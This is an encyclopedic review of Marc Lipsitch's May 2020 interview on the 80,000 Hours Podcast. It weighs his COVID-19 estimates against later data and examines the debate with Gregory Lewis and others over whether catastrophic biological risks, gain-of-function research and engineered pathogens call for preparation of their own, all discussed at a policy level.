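# Marc Lipsitch on the 80,000 Hours Podcast: COVID-19, pandemic preparedness and catastrophic biological risk

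## The interview and what Lipsitch said about COVID-19

On 18 May 2020 the 80,000 Hours Podcast released a 97-minute interview with Marc Lipsitch, an American epidemiologist who studies how infectious diseases spread and how populations become immune to them. Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, interviewed him. Most American states had begun to lift their restrictions, and there was no vaccine yet. The interview was mainly about COVID-19, but the two spent about five minutes discussing much worse pandemics, of the kind that could damage civilisation. Lipsitch disagreed on this subject with 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to build careers around preventing such catastrophes. He said he could not think of any useful way to prepare for them that would not also help prepare for something like COVID-19.

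### The host and the guest

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. Two Oxford students started it in 2011 and named it after the length of a career: 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. It considers itself part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. People in the movement usually choose a broad problem, or "cause area", before they choose a project. In an early podcast episode, *Howie Lempel on why we aren't worried enough about the next pandemic*, Wiblin and Lempel (2017) explained how 80,000 Hours and its largest donor, the foundation Open Philanthropy, chose theirs by looking for large problems that few people were working on and where more effort would make a difference. The same year, Claire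 Zabel of Open Philanthropy gave a talk on biosecurity as a cause area, alongside AI, farm animal welfare and global poverty.

Longtermism is the view that protecting humanity's long-run future is a key moral priority. For a longtermist, a disaster that permanently sets humanity back is far worse than one from which it recovers. Gregory Lewis wrote *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, 80,000 Hours' main case for work in this area as of spring 2020, from that standpoint. Global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs) are risks of biological events so large that governments cannot control them and civilisation may suffer lasting damage. One definition, quoted in *For the Good of the Globe*, focuses on the loss of control by governments and the private sector together, while Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, stress severe damage to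 civilisation and its long-term survival. Lewis suggests, in what he calls guesswork, that an event starts to threaten civilisation when it kills around 10% of humanity.

COVID-19 was nowhere near that. *For the Good of the Globe* cites a World Health Organization figure of about fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly 0.2% of the world's population, so Lewis's threshold lies some fifty times higher. The gap between a COVID-scale pandemic, which kills millions without threatening civilisation, and a GCBR is what Wiblin and Lipsitch disagreed about. (80,000 Hours has since changed its emphasis. It has put most of its effort into AI since early 2025, and 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours*, names biological risks that AI makes worse as one part of that focus.)

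In 2020, Lipsitch was a professor at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and director of its Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics. He earned a doctorate in zoology from Oxford in 1995, and in 2003 his group produced one of the early estimates of how easily the original SARS virus spread. After the interview, he helped set up a forecasting centre at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and helped direct it for its first year. He moved to Stanford on 1 January 2026. In Stanford Medicine's *Q&A with Dr. Marc Lipsitch* (2026), he said that biosecurity could become a formal part of his job there.

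Lipsitch and the effective altruists already knew each other. GiveWell's *Conversation with Marc Lipsitch about biosecurity* (2014) records the advice he gave the charity evaluator while it was considering the field. Lempel praised his work on the podcast in 2017, and a notice from Lipsitch's own centre, the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics' *CCDD Highlighted on 80,000 Hours Podcast*, reports that Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also recommended his group there. Lipsitch had also spoken at an effective altruism conference, so he had heard the case for GCBR work at first hand before he made his objection.

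Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Marc Lipsitch on whether we're winning or losing against COVID-19*, published the transcript with timestamps, which give this division after five minutes of introductions:

| Part of the interview | Minutes |
|---|---|
| COVID-19: the numbers, comparisons between countries, policy | 28 |
| Lessons for future pandemics | 4 |
| Global catastrophic biological risks | 5 |
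| Human challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines) | 7 |
| Disease surveillance, including random testing | 8 |
| Whom to trust | 15 |
| Epidemiology as a field, and how funders support it | 18 |
| Careers | 5 |

### The COVID-19 estimates

Wiblin asked how deadly the virus was. The infection fatality rate is the share of all infected people, detected or not, who die of the infection. Hospital records don't show this rate because many infected people never go to a hospital, so researchers use serological surveys, which test blood for antibodies to estimate how many people have had the virus. A few such surveys existed by May 2020, and Lipsitch estimated that the American rate was between 0.2% and 1.5%, very likely under 1% and probably above 0.4%.

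That was a good estimate. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), a Lancet analysis that drew on more than 2,000 surveys, gives a median ratio across countries of 0.466% in April 2020, falling to 0.314% by January 2021. *Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies in France* gives 0.84% for France during the first wave. For the United States, *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020* estimates that 28% of the population had caught the virus by 1 January 2021 and about 0.12% had died of it, which implies a rough ratio of a little over 0.4%. Another American model, in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys*, uses 0.68% when it compares deaths with infections. Both American figures fall in the middle of Lipsitch's range, the part he said he considered most likely, though neither is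 a fully independent test because models like these infer infections partly from deaths.

The Lancet analysis estimates that some countries did exceed 1.5%, with rates in July 2020 of about 1.7% in Spain and Japan and 2.1% in Portugal, though with wide margins of error. Lipsitch was speaking only of the United States, and he had warned that risk varied so much between people that a slightly unrepresentative sample could produce a badly wrong rate. The analysis's estimates by age support his warning. They put the fatality rate at 0.06% at age 30, 1% at 60 and 20% at 90. The analysis also attributes about three quarters of the variation between the countries in its sample to the age of their populations.

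He was further off on the number of infections. He guessed that a high single-digit percentage of Americans had caught the virus, and added that he could be wrong. *State-level tracking of COVID-19 in the United States* puts the share at 3.7% on 1 June, two weeks after the interview came out, or about half his figure. Bajema, Wiegand and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence in the US as of September 2020*, tested nearly 178,000 leftover blood samples from later that summer and still found antibodies in fewer than 10% of people in 42 of 49 jurisdictions.

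The likely reason is where the early data came from. Lipsitch mentioned Chelsea, a city in Massachusetts where around 30% of the people in one study had signs of infection, and he stressed that the figure differed enormously from place to place. State-level estimates did vary widely, from about 16% in New York to around 2% in California and under 1% in Maine. With few surveys outside the hard-hit cities, any national estimate was bound to be unreliable. In 2026, Lipsitch told Stanford Medicine that the country had lacked reliable data even on something as basic as how many people had been infected.

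He made one forecast from this number. If 5% or 10% of Americans had had the virus by May, he could not imagine a vaccine or a really good treatment arriving before that share had roughly doubled. By the early months of vaccination, it had far more than doubled. The two American models give different totals, 28% by the start of January 2021 and 19.7% by early March, but both are at least five times the June estimate.

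Lipsitch was also fairly optimistic about immunity. A study published in *Cell* just before the recording had found that most people who recovered developed both antibodies and T cells, the white blood cells that recognise infected cells and help to fight them. He concluded that virtually everyone would have some level of immunity, but said that nobody yet knew how much protection it gave. The French survey and the Lancet analysis don't contradict that conclusion, but they do mean that immunity from infection was much less lasting than a listener might have hoped. In the French survey, only about 70% of people with antibodies had detectable neutralising antibodies, which can stop the virus from entering cells. The Lancet analysis had to correct its data for antibody tests that lost sensitivity over time and for reinfection by variants that escaped earlier immunity.

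### Islands, borders and contact tracing

Lipsitch thought the United States was already letting people catch the virus gradually, whatever its officials intended, and that probably only islands could do better than slow the spread. New Zealand and Taiwan had clearly succeeded, but Singapore, an island with excellent public health services, had lost control in April. Lipsitch also said he did not know why Vietnam and Thailand, which are not islands, had suffered so much less than expected.

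The claim has not held up well. Vietnam has a long land border with China, and South Korea is not an island, though its closed northern border isolates it by land. Each recorded fewer than a thousand deaths in 2020, while the United States reported about 348,000. Vietnam lost control in mid-2021, before most of its people were vaccinated, whereas South Korea had its largest waves after most of its people had been vaccinated. That counts as doing better by Lipsitch's own reasoning, since he argued for delay so that a vaccine or treatment could protect more people.

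A country could also do better than a gradual spread through everyone without matching Vietnam's results. The French lockdown kept the share of people with antibodies almost level, at 4.1% in mid-April and 4.9% in mid-May. Within the United States, *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020* estimates that 6.5% of people in Vermont had caught the virus by the end of the year, against 45.7% in Arizona. These estimates differ greatly even though no sea separates the two states, but the margins of error are wide, and density, weather and luck probably explain part of the difference.

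Lipsitch doubted that contact tracing, in which health workers find the people an infected person has met and ask them to isolate, could be the main way to control COVID-19. He wanted to keep it as one tool among several. He pointed to South Korea and Singapore, perhaps the two countries best placed to make it work. South Korea had brought cases down to tiny numbers, then loosened social distancing with tracing in place and found that tracing was not enough.

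He argues that tracing can act only on detected infections. Near the start of the intense period in the United States, New York City's health department was tracing contacts when it knew of perhaps 5% or 10% of cases, so even perfect tracing would have left the other 90% or more untouched. The work also kept staff from more useful jobs until the mayor agreed to stop insisting on it. Testing later improved, and *State-level tracking of COVID-19 in the United States* estimates that by the start of June California was detecting 59% of new infections and Connecticut 53%, again with wide margins. Tracing was then less hopeless than it had been in New York in the spring, but these estimates still leave more than 40% of new infections undetected in each state, which supports his view that the policy could not rely on tracing alone.

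Lipsitch was cautious about comparing countries. He said anyone can pick two countries that differ in some interesting way and tell a story about them, and that places the virus reached before the world understood the threat had bad luck. The strongest pattern he saw was that countries that acted early had done better. He nonetheless doubted that China could have stopped the virus at the outset, because other countries had more warning and still failed. For the United States, he blamed the lack of a national strategy. He had been almost alone among his acquaintances in supporting President Trump's limits on travel from China, because he expected the government to use the extra time to build up protective equipment and hospital capacity, but he said the limits turned out to be the whole policy.

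### Models, forecasts and whom to trust

Lipsitch thought that most of the public argument about epidemic models in spring 2020 rested on a misunderstanding. To him, a model is an if/then statement. The modeller combines what is known about the disease with an assumption about behaviour (say, that social distancing cuts transmission by a certain amount for two months and then stops) and works out what would follow. There is no single best model, because different models answer different questions. The team at Imperial College London changed its projections because it had changed its assumptions about policy and behaviour. Critics attacked the team for this, but a model that gave the same answer whatever the assumptions would be broken.

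He did not defend every model. The one from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research institute, fitted a curve to the data without representing how infection passes from person to person, and he thought it unhelpful despite its fame. (The institute's later work was another matter: it supplied inputs to the Lancet analysis of fatality rates.)

The mistake he found most instructive was in a paper by Pan and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They had concluded that the Wuhan lockdown of 23 January 2020 was not enough by itself to make cases fall, and that the epidemic came under control only when the authorities began to isolate people outside their homes, by force if necessary. They based this on daily estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. Lipsitch thought their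 method was perfectly good, perhaps the best available, but it requires the analyst to match each estimate carefully to the right day, and he thought they had not done so. If the estimates are dated too late, a fall that began with the lockdown will appear to begin some time after it, and the analyst will attribute it to whatever measures the authorities introduced in the meantime.

In a *New York Times* article, Jim Kim, Harvey Fineberg and a third writer drew partly on the Wuhan result to say that Americans would have to get used to involuntary separation from their families. Lipsitch called this "piling bad civic policy on top of bad science". He attributed the technical error to some of the project's leaders not being infectious disease modellers.

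This fits his general advice to trust people who had worked on infectious disease for a long time. He named groups in Hong Kong, London and the Netherlands, and admitted to some bias. He did not consider a Nobel Prize in another subject a qualification, and thought physicists and other newcomers knew plenty of mathematics but lacked a feel for messy data. A rise in reported cases may only mean more testing, and deaths lag behind infections, so someone who takes the counts literally will go wrong however elegant their model is. He was happy to listen to outsiders who understood this, and thought some of the creative ideas would have to come from them.

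Lipsitch suggested two tests for a listener who cannot judge the mathematics: whether the researcher says plainly what is uncertain and what the findings do not imply, and whether the researcher can explain the result clearly. He thought many people who do poor work do not know why they got their results, whereas his field ultimately comes down to "multiplication, division, and a little bit of calculus". The tests are useful, but they mostly catch overclaiming. Lipsitch passes both in this interview, but his estimate of American infections was still too high by about a factor of two.

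Wiblin then cited an early analysis suggesting that large groups of mostly non-specialists had forecast COVID-19 quite a bit more accurately than infectious disease experts. Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich at the University of Massachusetts had been asking the experts to forecast cases and deaths, and had teamed up with the Good Judgment Project and Metaculus, which combine forecasts from many people.

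Wiblin thought that people enjoyed the result because it made a good underdog story, but the contest seemed less fair to him the more he considered it. The experts were few and overworked, and may have spent only minutes on the survey, while some of the forecasters spent hours or days refining their models. The platforms also had many more participants and, unlike the survey, gave extra weight to those with good records. Few of the questions had been settled by May. These problems weaken the result as a comparison of expert knowledge with amateur judgement. They matter less to an official who just wants the better forecast, and Wiblin suggested that the platforms might be worth using for that reason alone. Lipsitch agreed that this was possible.

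Lipsitch's own, deeper reservation was that COVID-19 responded to ordinary changes in behaviour much more than dengue and seasonal influenza, the diseases on which Reich had partly built his reputation as a forecaster. To forecast deaths two months ahead, one had to predict both what governments would do and how the virus would respond, and disease modellers, he said, are "no smarter than anybody else about predicting policy". A forecaster could therefore be right for the wrong reasons. But this also limits his case for the specialists. If half the problem is predicting politicians and the public, there is little reason to expect epidemiologists to forecast better than others. Their advantage should show up in spotting an error like the one he saw in the Wuhan paper, or in saying what a given measure would do. When Wiblin proposed training epidemiologists as forecasters to give earlier warning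 next time, Lipsitch liked the idea and wanted to add virologists, who may have seen the danger sooner because they noticed how closely the new virus's genetic sequence resembled that of SARS.

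## Do the worst pandemics need preparation of their own?

Earlier warning would help against any pandemic, however deadly, and Lipsitch thinks nearly every other preparation worth making would too. Wiblin asked him whether experts on emerging diseases should focus more on the worst cases, such as a virus as contagious as the COVID-19 virus but with ten or fifty times its fatality rate. Lipsitch did not see what they would do differently.

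### Lipsitch's argument

In the transcript that Wiblin and Harris published, Lipsitch gives several reasons, some of which hold up better than others. He argues that the kinds of tools people develop for something like COVID-19 will either work against an extreme pandemic or all fail, in which case preparing for it is pointless. As he saw it, governments were already doing everything they could against COVID-19, so there were no further measures to save for a worse disease. Smaller pandemics are also more common, so work on them is more likely to be useful. And the people who would fight an extreme pandemic are the same people who were fighting COVID-19, or their successors. He found it hard to understand why some effective altruists talked as if somebody had already dealt with the smaller pandemics.

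Another part of his argument dates from his 2017 talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston. According to the summary in *Preventing catastrophic risks by mitigating subcatastrophic ones* (EA Global, 2017), many of the catastrophes that effective altruists worry about are likely to start as much smaller events that nobody manages to control. Infectious disease is the obvious example, because every epidemic starts with a few cases. Lipsitch turned the talk into a paper for *Health Security*, *If a Global Catastrophic Biological Risk Materializes, at What Stage Will We Recognize It?* The paper includes exceptions, such as an attacker releasing smallpox in many places at once. Otherwise the world gets a chance to stop the catastrophe while it is still an outbreak, and stopping an outbreak takes much the same work whatever it might have become.

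Wiblin said he was inclined to agree. He offered the regulation of dual-use research and action against weapons programmes as counterexamples, but Lipsitch did not accept them. Wiblin then suggested that if a disease had a fatality rate of 10% or 50%, many more countries might tolerate months of full lockdown on the Chinese model, so it could be worth studying measures that would be far too drastic for COVID-19. Lipsitch thought this reasonable and would make a "relatively modest investment" in such cases, though he doubted that it needed a hundred million dollars. But he maintained that each investment against COVID-like pandemics would bring "equal dividends" against the extreme ones, which is the claim 80,000 Hours has most reason to dispute.

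### Lewis's case for targeting the extremes

In his report for 80,000 Hours, Lewis sets a threshold of roughly 10% of humanity, which is high enough to exclude some terrible things. One attempt to model the worst case for antibiotic resistance estimated that it would kill 100 million people over 35 years. Lewis still excludes it because humanity survived without antibiotics for most of its history.

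Lewis doubts that nature will produce a GCBR. The Black Death killed around 10% of the world's population and the 1918 influenza between 2.5% and 5%, and he counts neither as a GCBR. Humans have also survived for about 200,000 years, which would be surprising if natural disease had a large chance of destroying them in any given century. But that survival isn't evidence that engineered pathogens are safe, because they are too new. Scientists have already built polio, the 1918 influenza strain and horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from scratch. Evolution selects pathogens for how well they reproduce, not how much harm they do, so someone who wanted to cause harm might make something worse than nature has. He puts the chance of a human-caused GCBR this century at around 1% or more, and the chance of a natural one below that.

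Among human-caused events he worries more about deliberate attacks than accidents. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, published his reasoning a month before Lipsitch's interview. Accidents are probably more frequent, he said, because most people mean well, but someone who is trying to cause a disaster is more likely to succeed. He compared this with cars: accidents kill far more people in total, while attacks in which a driver rams a crowd kill more people on average each time. He called all of this deeply uncertain. If he is right, though, the exception in Lipsitch's paper matters more than it first appears to, because a smallpox release in many places is exactly the sort of event Lewis has in mind. (An attacker who released a pathogen in only one place would still start a small outbreak, and Lipsitch's argument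 would apply to that.)

The numbers most often attached to this case come from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. Participants estimated the chance that the single biggest engineered or natural pandemic before 2100 would reach a given size, and the medians were:

| Biggest pandemic before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
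|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Natural | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but only one-fortieth as likely to kill everybody. If that is even roughly right, the worst pandemics have different causes from less severe ones, and preparing for a typical pandemic mostly doesn't address the source of the worst ones.

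The survey is still weak evidence. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use it in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) but warn that the answers were probably subjective and unreliable. Nobody had tested or trained the participants as forecasters, or corrected the results for who chose to respond. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes may also be unusually worried about them.

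Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore tried other methods, which give much lower figures. One starts with an estimate, from a risk assessment of laboratory work on potential pandemic pathogens, that American research has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of causing an accidental global pandemic. They double this to include deliberate misuse, multiply by four to cover the rest of the world, and assume, somewhat arbitrarily as they admit, that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction or something comparable. The result is at most about one in a million per year. Another method extrapolates from past terrorist attacks and gives 0.00014% per year, or about 0.014% per century, which is less than a hundredth of the survey's 2%.

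The extrapolation supports an argument against Lipsitch that doesn't depend on longtermism. In the data on chemical and biological terrorism, attacks that kill ten times as many people are only about three times rarer, so they account for roughly three times as many expected deaths. Small attacks are more common, as Lipsitch says of small pandemics, but most of the expected deaths come from the rare enormous ones, so someone who only wanted to save lives might still concentrate on those. But the pattern comes from attacks and wars, not natural outbreaks, and the method extends it to an attack that kills five billion people. Lewis himself calls this an extremely large leap, because other factors could change the pattern at that scale.

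Newer estimates leave the size of the risk uncertain. 80,000 Hours' current profile of the problem, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, prefers the results of a tournament in which subject experts and experienced forecasters estimated extreme risks. The two groups' median estimates of the chance of a biological event killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100 were between about 1% and 3%. Their medians for extinction ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, a five-hundredfold difference. The profile notes that there is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over decades, and that the experts already worked on catastrophic risks.

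### An argument about allocation

Lewis accepts the overlap that Lipsitch insists on. In his report for 80,000 Hours, he agrees that most measures serve both purposes, since surveillance can detect large and small outbreaks, and efforts to stop the spread of weapons can prevent large and small attacks. He also accepts that a GCBR would be awful by anybody's standards, so people working on conventional biosecurity already have some reason to prevent one. But he objects that conventional priorities produce a portfolio only roughly suited to preventing GCBRs.

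Lewis compares the choice to investing. A funder can "buy the index" by putting money into biosecurity in general and accepting whatever share of the benefit falls on extreme risks. It can steer existing work towards those risks, for instance by adapting a programme or dividing a budget differently. Or it can pay for separate work that has little to do with the existing field. Lewis thinks people who choose carefully can "beat the index", and he prefers steering existing work to building something separate, because the field is large and has much to offer. He allows that buying the index could compete if wide interest in ordinary biosecurity made it much cheaper to expand.

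An example shows why the overlap doesn't settle whether the worst pandemics need preparation of their own. Suppose that COVID-scale pandemics will kill 50 million people this century, and that there is a 1% chance of an extreme pandemic that would kill 2 billion, or 20 million expected deaths. Project A expands vaccine production. It would prevent 10% of the deaths in COVID-scale pandemics but only 2% in the extreme one, which moves too fast for vaccines to help much. Project B, at the same cost, stocks respirators for essential workers. It would prevent 4% of the deaths in COVID-scale pandemics and 10% in the extreme one.

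| Expected deaths prevented | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-scale pandemics | 5 million | 2 million |
| Extreme pandemic, at a 1% chance | 0.4 million | 2 million |
| Total, at a 1% chance | 5.4 million | 4 million |
| Total, at a 2% chance | 5.8 million | 6 million |

Both projects help against both kinds of pandemic, so neither is the distinctive activity Lipsitch could not think of. Project A is better if the extreme pandemic has a 1% chance, but Project B is slightly better at 2%. A longtermist who keeps the chance at 1% but counts each death in the extreme case twice, because of the damage to humanity's future, gets the same totals as in the last row. Many longtermists would count them far more than twice. Lipsitch's "equal dividends" would follow only if projects that were equally good against COVID-scale pandemics were also equally good against extreme ones, and he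 gives no reason to expect that.

The results depend heavily on how much weight one gives the future, which is a moral question. Lewis reports Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate that an imagined $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1% would cost between $0.13 and $1,600 per year of healthy life, counting everybody who might live in the future. Lewis made a parallel estimate that counts only lives cut short, and got between $1,500 and $26,000, even though he assumed a higher risk. That is still competitive with health spending in wealthy countries, but no longer far better value than the alternatives.

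Even people who care about the long run can dispute the case for concentrating on the very worst events. In a blog post, GiveWell (2015) distinguished between minimising expected deaths and protecting humanity's long-term potential. For pandemics, it found no clear case for focusing only on preventing extinction rather than on global catastrophes more broadly. This resembles Lipsitch's view but differs from it, because the lesser catastrophes GiveWell had in mind could still be far larger than COVID-19.

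### How well the premises hold up

The pandemic is good evidence for part of what Lipsitch said, that nobody had adequately prepared for even the less severe pandemics. A country that could not supply its hospitals with protective equipment, or find out how many people had the virus, was not ready to move on from ordinary preparedness to preparing for something worse.

Lipsitch's point about people also has support from Tom Inglesby, whom Lewis quotes in the notes to his 80,000 Hours report. Inglesby did not expect a lasting community of professionals to form around GCBRs alone. He said that people have to understand normal epidemics to understand a catastrophic one, and that specialists who cut themselves off from the rest of the field would lose credibility with other scientists. But he still wanted dedicated study of the worst cases, and he listed some work that does not fit naturally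 with the fight against everyday epidemics, including the Biological Weapons Convention and codes of conduct for scientists. The same people may well do both kinds of work, but the work specific to the worst cases might not get done without funding.

Lipsitch doubted that China could have stopped COVID-19, which counts against the idea that catastrophes can be stopped while they are small. He told Wiblin that nobody would know for sure, and that the world might have been spared if there had been only three or eight cases and the authorities had isolated them properly. But Singapore had lost control despite more warning and few early cases, and he was not sure that China could have done what New Zealand did.

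If that is right, early containment is an unreliable defence against a virus as contagious as this one and much more lethal, which strengthens the case for having something ready when containment fails. But Singapore is an imperfect comparison, because travellers could keep bringing the virus back, whereas China at the very beginning would have faced a single local outbreak. A deadlier disease might also be easier to contain, because people would notice it sooner and, as Wiblin said, accept harsher measures. Lipsitch himself placed COVID-19 "on the borderline" of what an early response can stop and said that the wrong lesson would be not to try. So his premise still holds as advice to act early, but it isn't enough on its own to prepare for the extreme case.

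The weakest claim is that governments were doing everything they knew how to do. Lipsitch said in the same interview that every sensible way forward needed considerably more testing, and that researchers should be looking harder for drugs to treat early infection. He was also campaigning for challenge trials, which nobody had yet begun. He may have meant only that governments were not saving any measure for a worse disease, but that isn't quite true either. Most American states were lifting restrictions, and Lipsitch had condemned the proposal to separate infected Americans from their families by force. He might judge forced separation differently if a disease killed half of those it infected, and planning how to do it humanely would be preparation for the extreme case.

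This also suggests that his two categories, pandemics that existing tools can handle and pandemics that nothing can, may leave out a third. In a pandemic of this third kind, the usual tools would fail, but extra preparation would keep enough people alive, and enough power stations and water plants running, for society to recover. Lewis's approach makes most sense if such pandemics are possible.

### Three possible counterexamples

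Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Millett's co-author, went on to fund biosecurity work at Open Philanthropy, and in 2025 he set out a four-part plan for surviving even an engineered pandemic. It combines protective equipment, ways to keep pathogens out of buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. Its best-known proposal is to stockpile cheap reusable respirators, which seal against the face and filter the air. These can be chosen without knowing which pathogen will arrive, and they would have helped in the spring of 2020, so the proposal doesn't refute Lipsitch. But it does illustrate the allocation problem. Someone planning for another COVID-19 might buy enough respirators for hospitals, while someone planning for a disease with a 50% fatality rate would want enough for everyone who keeps food, water and electricity flowing. They would also want the respirators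 in storage beforehand, since there might be no time to make them.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has described a harder case, the "stealth" pandemic, in which a virus spreads slowly, causes few symptoms for a long time, and infects a large part of humanity before anybody notices. It would resemble HIV, which can go unnoticed in a person for years, rather than COVID-19. Such a pandemic would begin small, as Lipsitch expects, but nobody would recognise it at that stage, because ordinary surveillance depends on sick people turning up at clinics. To find it, someone would have to sequence the genetic material in sewage or in samples from healthy people and look for anything unfamiliar that was becoming more common. That system might give a few extra days or weeks of warning of a fast virus, but it could give years of extra warning of a stealth pandemic.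 A planner considering only COVID-scale pandemics might therefore reasonably decide that it was not worth the money.

Mirror bacteria come closest to a counterexample. Many of the molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves. DNA is right-handed, and proteins consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. 80,000 Hours recounts that in December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such organisms, warned that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and would have few natural predators. The bacteria could persist in soil and dust as well as in infected bodies. Nobody can make them yet, but it might become possible in less than a decade. The group wants scientists to avoid this line of research unless someone shows that it is safe.

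An agreement not to build mirror bacteria would not prevent another COVID-19, and there is no obvious smaller version of the danger to practise on. Lipsitch could reply that institutions able to govern dangerous research in general would govern this too. That is a fair point, but somebody still had to study this particular danger, and a focus on COVID-like pandemics gave them no reason to. The work need not be expensive, so it would fit within the modest investment he was willing to make.

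### The position now

80,000 Hours still thinks that work on the worst outcomes should receive more money and attention. In its profile of the problem, it guesses that natural pandemics are becoming more frequent but much less damaging, and that the danger from engineered ones is growing. It puts American spending on biodefence at $27 billion in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2019, and says that relatively few people in the field work specifically on catastrophic risks. But it also recommends the work to people who don't share its concern for the far future, partly because large pandemics do so much harm to people alive today, which is close to Lipsitch's view.

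The profile also calls AI "especially threatening", because it could give more people the tools to make a pathogen. Lipsitch and Wiblin did not discuss AI in 2020. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the earlier tournament, asked specialists in biosecurity and biology about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. A follow-up test indicated that one model had already done so. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the median fell back to 0.4%. These figures are opinions, and answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. Lewis noted in 2020 that many weapons programmes had understood the science but still struggled with the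 practical work. The forecasts also include epidemics far smaller than COVID-19. If the forecasters are right, AI makes dangerous pathogens more likely across Lipsitch's whole spectrum. That adds to the case for controlling their creation, but does not show how much of the effort should go to the extreme end.

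## Risky pathogen research and biological weapons

Wiblin gave two counterexamples that also aimed to control the creation of dangerous pathogens: rules on dual-use research (research done for a good purpose whose results or products could also cause great harm) and action against biological weapons programmes. Lipsitch answered that dual-use research mattered partly because it could cause a pandemic fifty times worse than COVID-19, but also because it could cause one like COVID-19. He added that he was taking no position on where the virus came from.

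Wiblin and Lipsitch each spend only a few sentences on risky pathogen research and biological weapons in the published transcript, and Lipsitch offers no figures. By then he had been making the case against such research in print for years.

### The risk from one laboratory

In the early 2000s, H5N1 bird flu killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two research groups, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, wanted to know which genetic changes might let it spread more easily. They made strains that travelled through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. As *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts, a US advisory board feared that the details could help someone build a weapon, and asked both groups to delay publication. Flu researchers then announced a 60-day pause in such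 work, but it lasted more than eight months.

Gain-of-function research is any research that gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and most of it is harmless. The dispute is about the small part that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk of this work with bird flu by multiplying the chance of a pandemic by the deaths it would cause. They started from American accident reports, which recorded four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. The rest of the calculation goes as follows, for a world of 7 billion people:

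| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| **Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year** | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of humanity infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| **Deaths in the pandemic** | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| **Expected deaths per laboratory-year** | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

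The paper itself gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths in the pandemic, and 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The 2 million should probably be 20 million, since a 0.01% chance of 20 million deaths equals 2,000 expected deaths.

This argument does not depend on human extinction. At the low end, the pandemic is about as deadly as the first two years of COVID-19, and a single laboratory would cause 1,700 expected deaths per year of work. At the high end, the pandemic kills about 23% of humanity, well past Lewis's threshold for a global catastrophe. The same accident could therefore fall almost anywhere on Lipsitch's spectrum, and a decision not to make the virus prevents all of these outcomes. Someone who cares only about COVID-scale pandemics has the same reason to want that decision as someone who cares only about the worst ones. This makes it a better example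 for Lipsitch than vaccines or respirators.

The risk also adds up across laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories that were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would together have a 1.4% to 15% chance of starting a pandemic within ten years.

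Lipsitch and Inglesby called their calculation illustrative. They said it could overstate the risk because most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra safeguards, and because a strain that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It could also understate the risk, because their accident rate is a minimum (the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels) and other countries may have weaker standards than the United States.

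### What the research is for

Defenders of the experiments argue that the same changes can arise in nature. Flu viruses mutate constantly in birds and other animals, and one of them may eventually acquire the mutations it needs to spread between people. If scientists know those mutations, they can look for them in samples from animals, concentrate on the strains that have them, and start on a vaccine before the first human outbreak. Some experts had doubted that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, and only an experiment could show that a few mutations were enough for it to spread between ferrets. Fouchier adds that natural flu pandemics have occurred roughly every thirty years over the last century, so he considers the next one far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory.

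Scientists at the CDC reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia because H5N1 samples there carried mutations identified in the ferret experiments. This challenged Lipsitch and Inglesby's 2014 statement that they saw no discernible influence of the experiments on preparations for H5N1. They replied that nobody knew whether the strains the CDC singled out were more dangerous than average. The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes, and the 2009 pandemic strain lacked one of the changes that experts treated as a warning sign.

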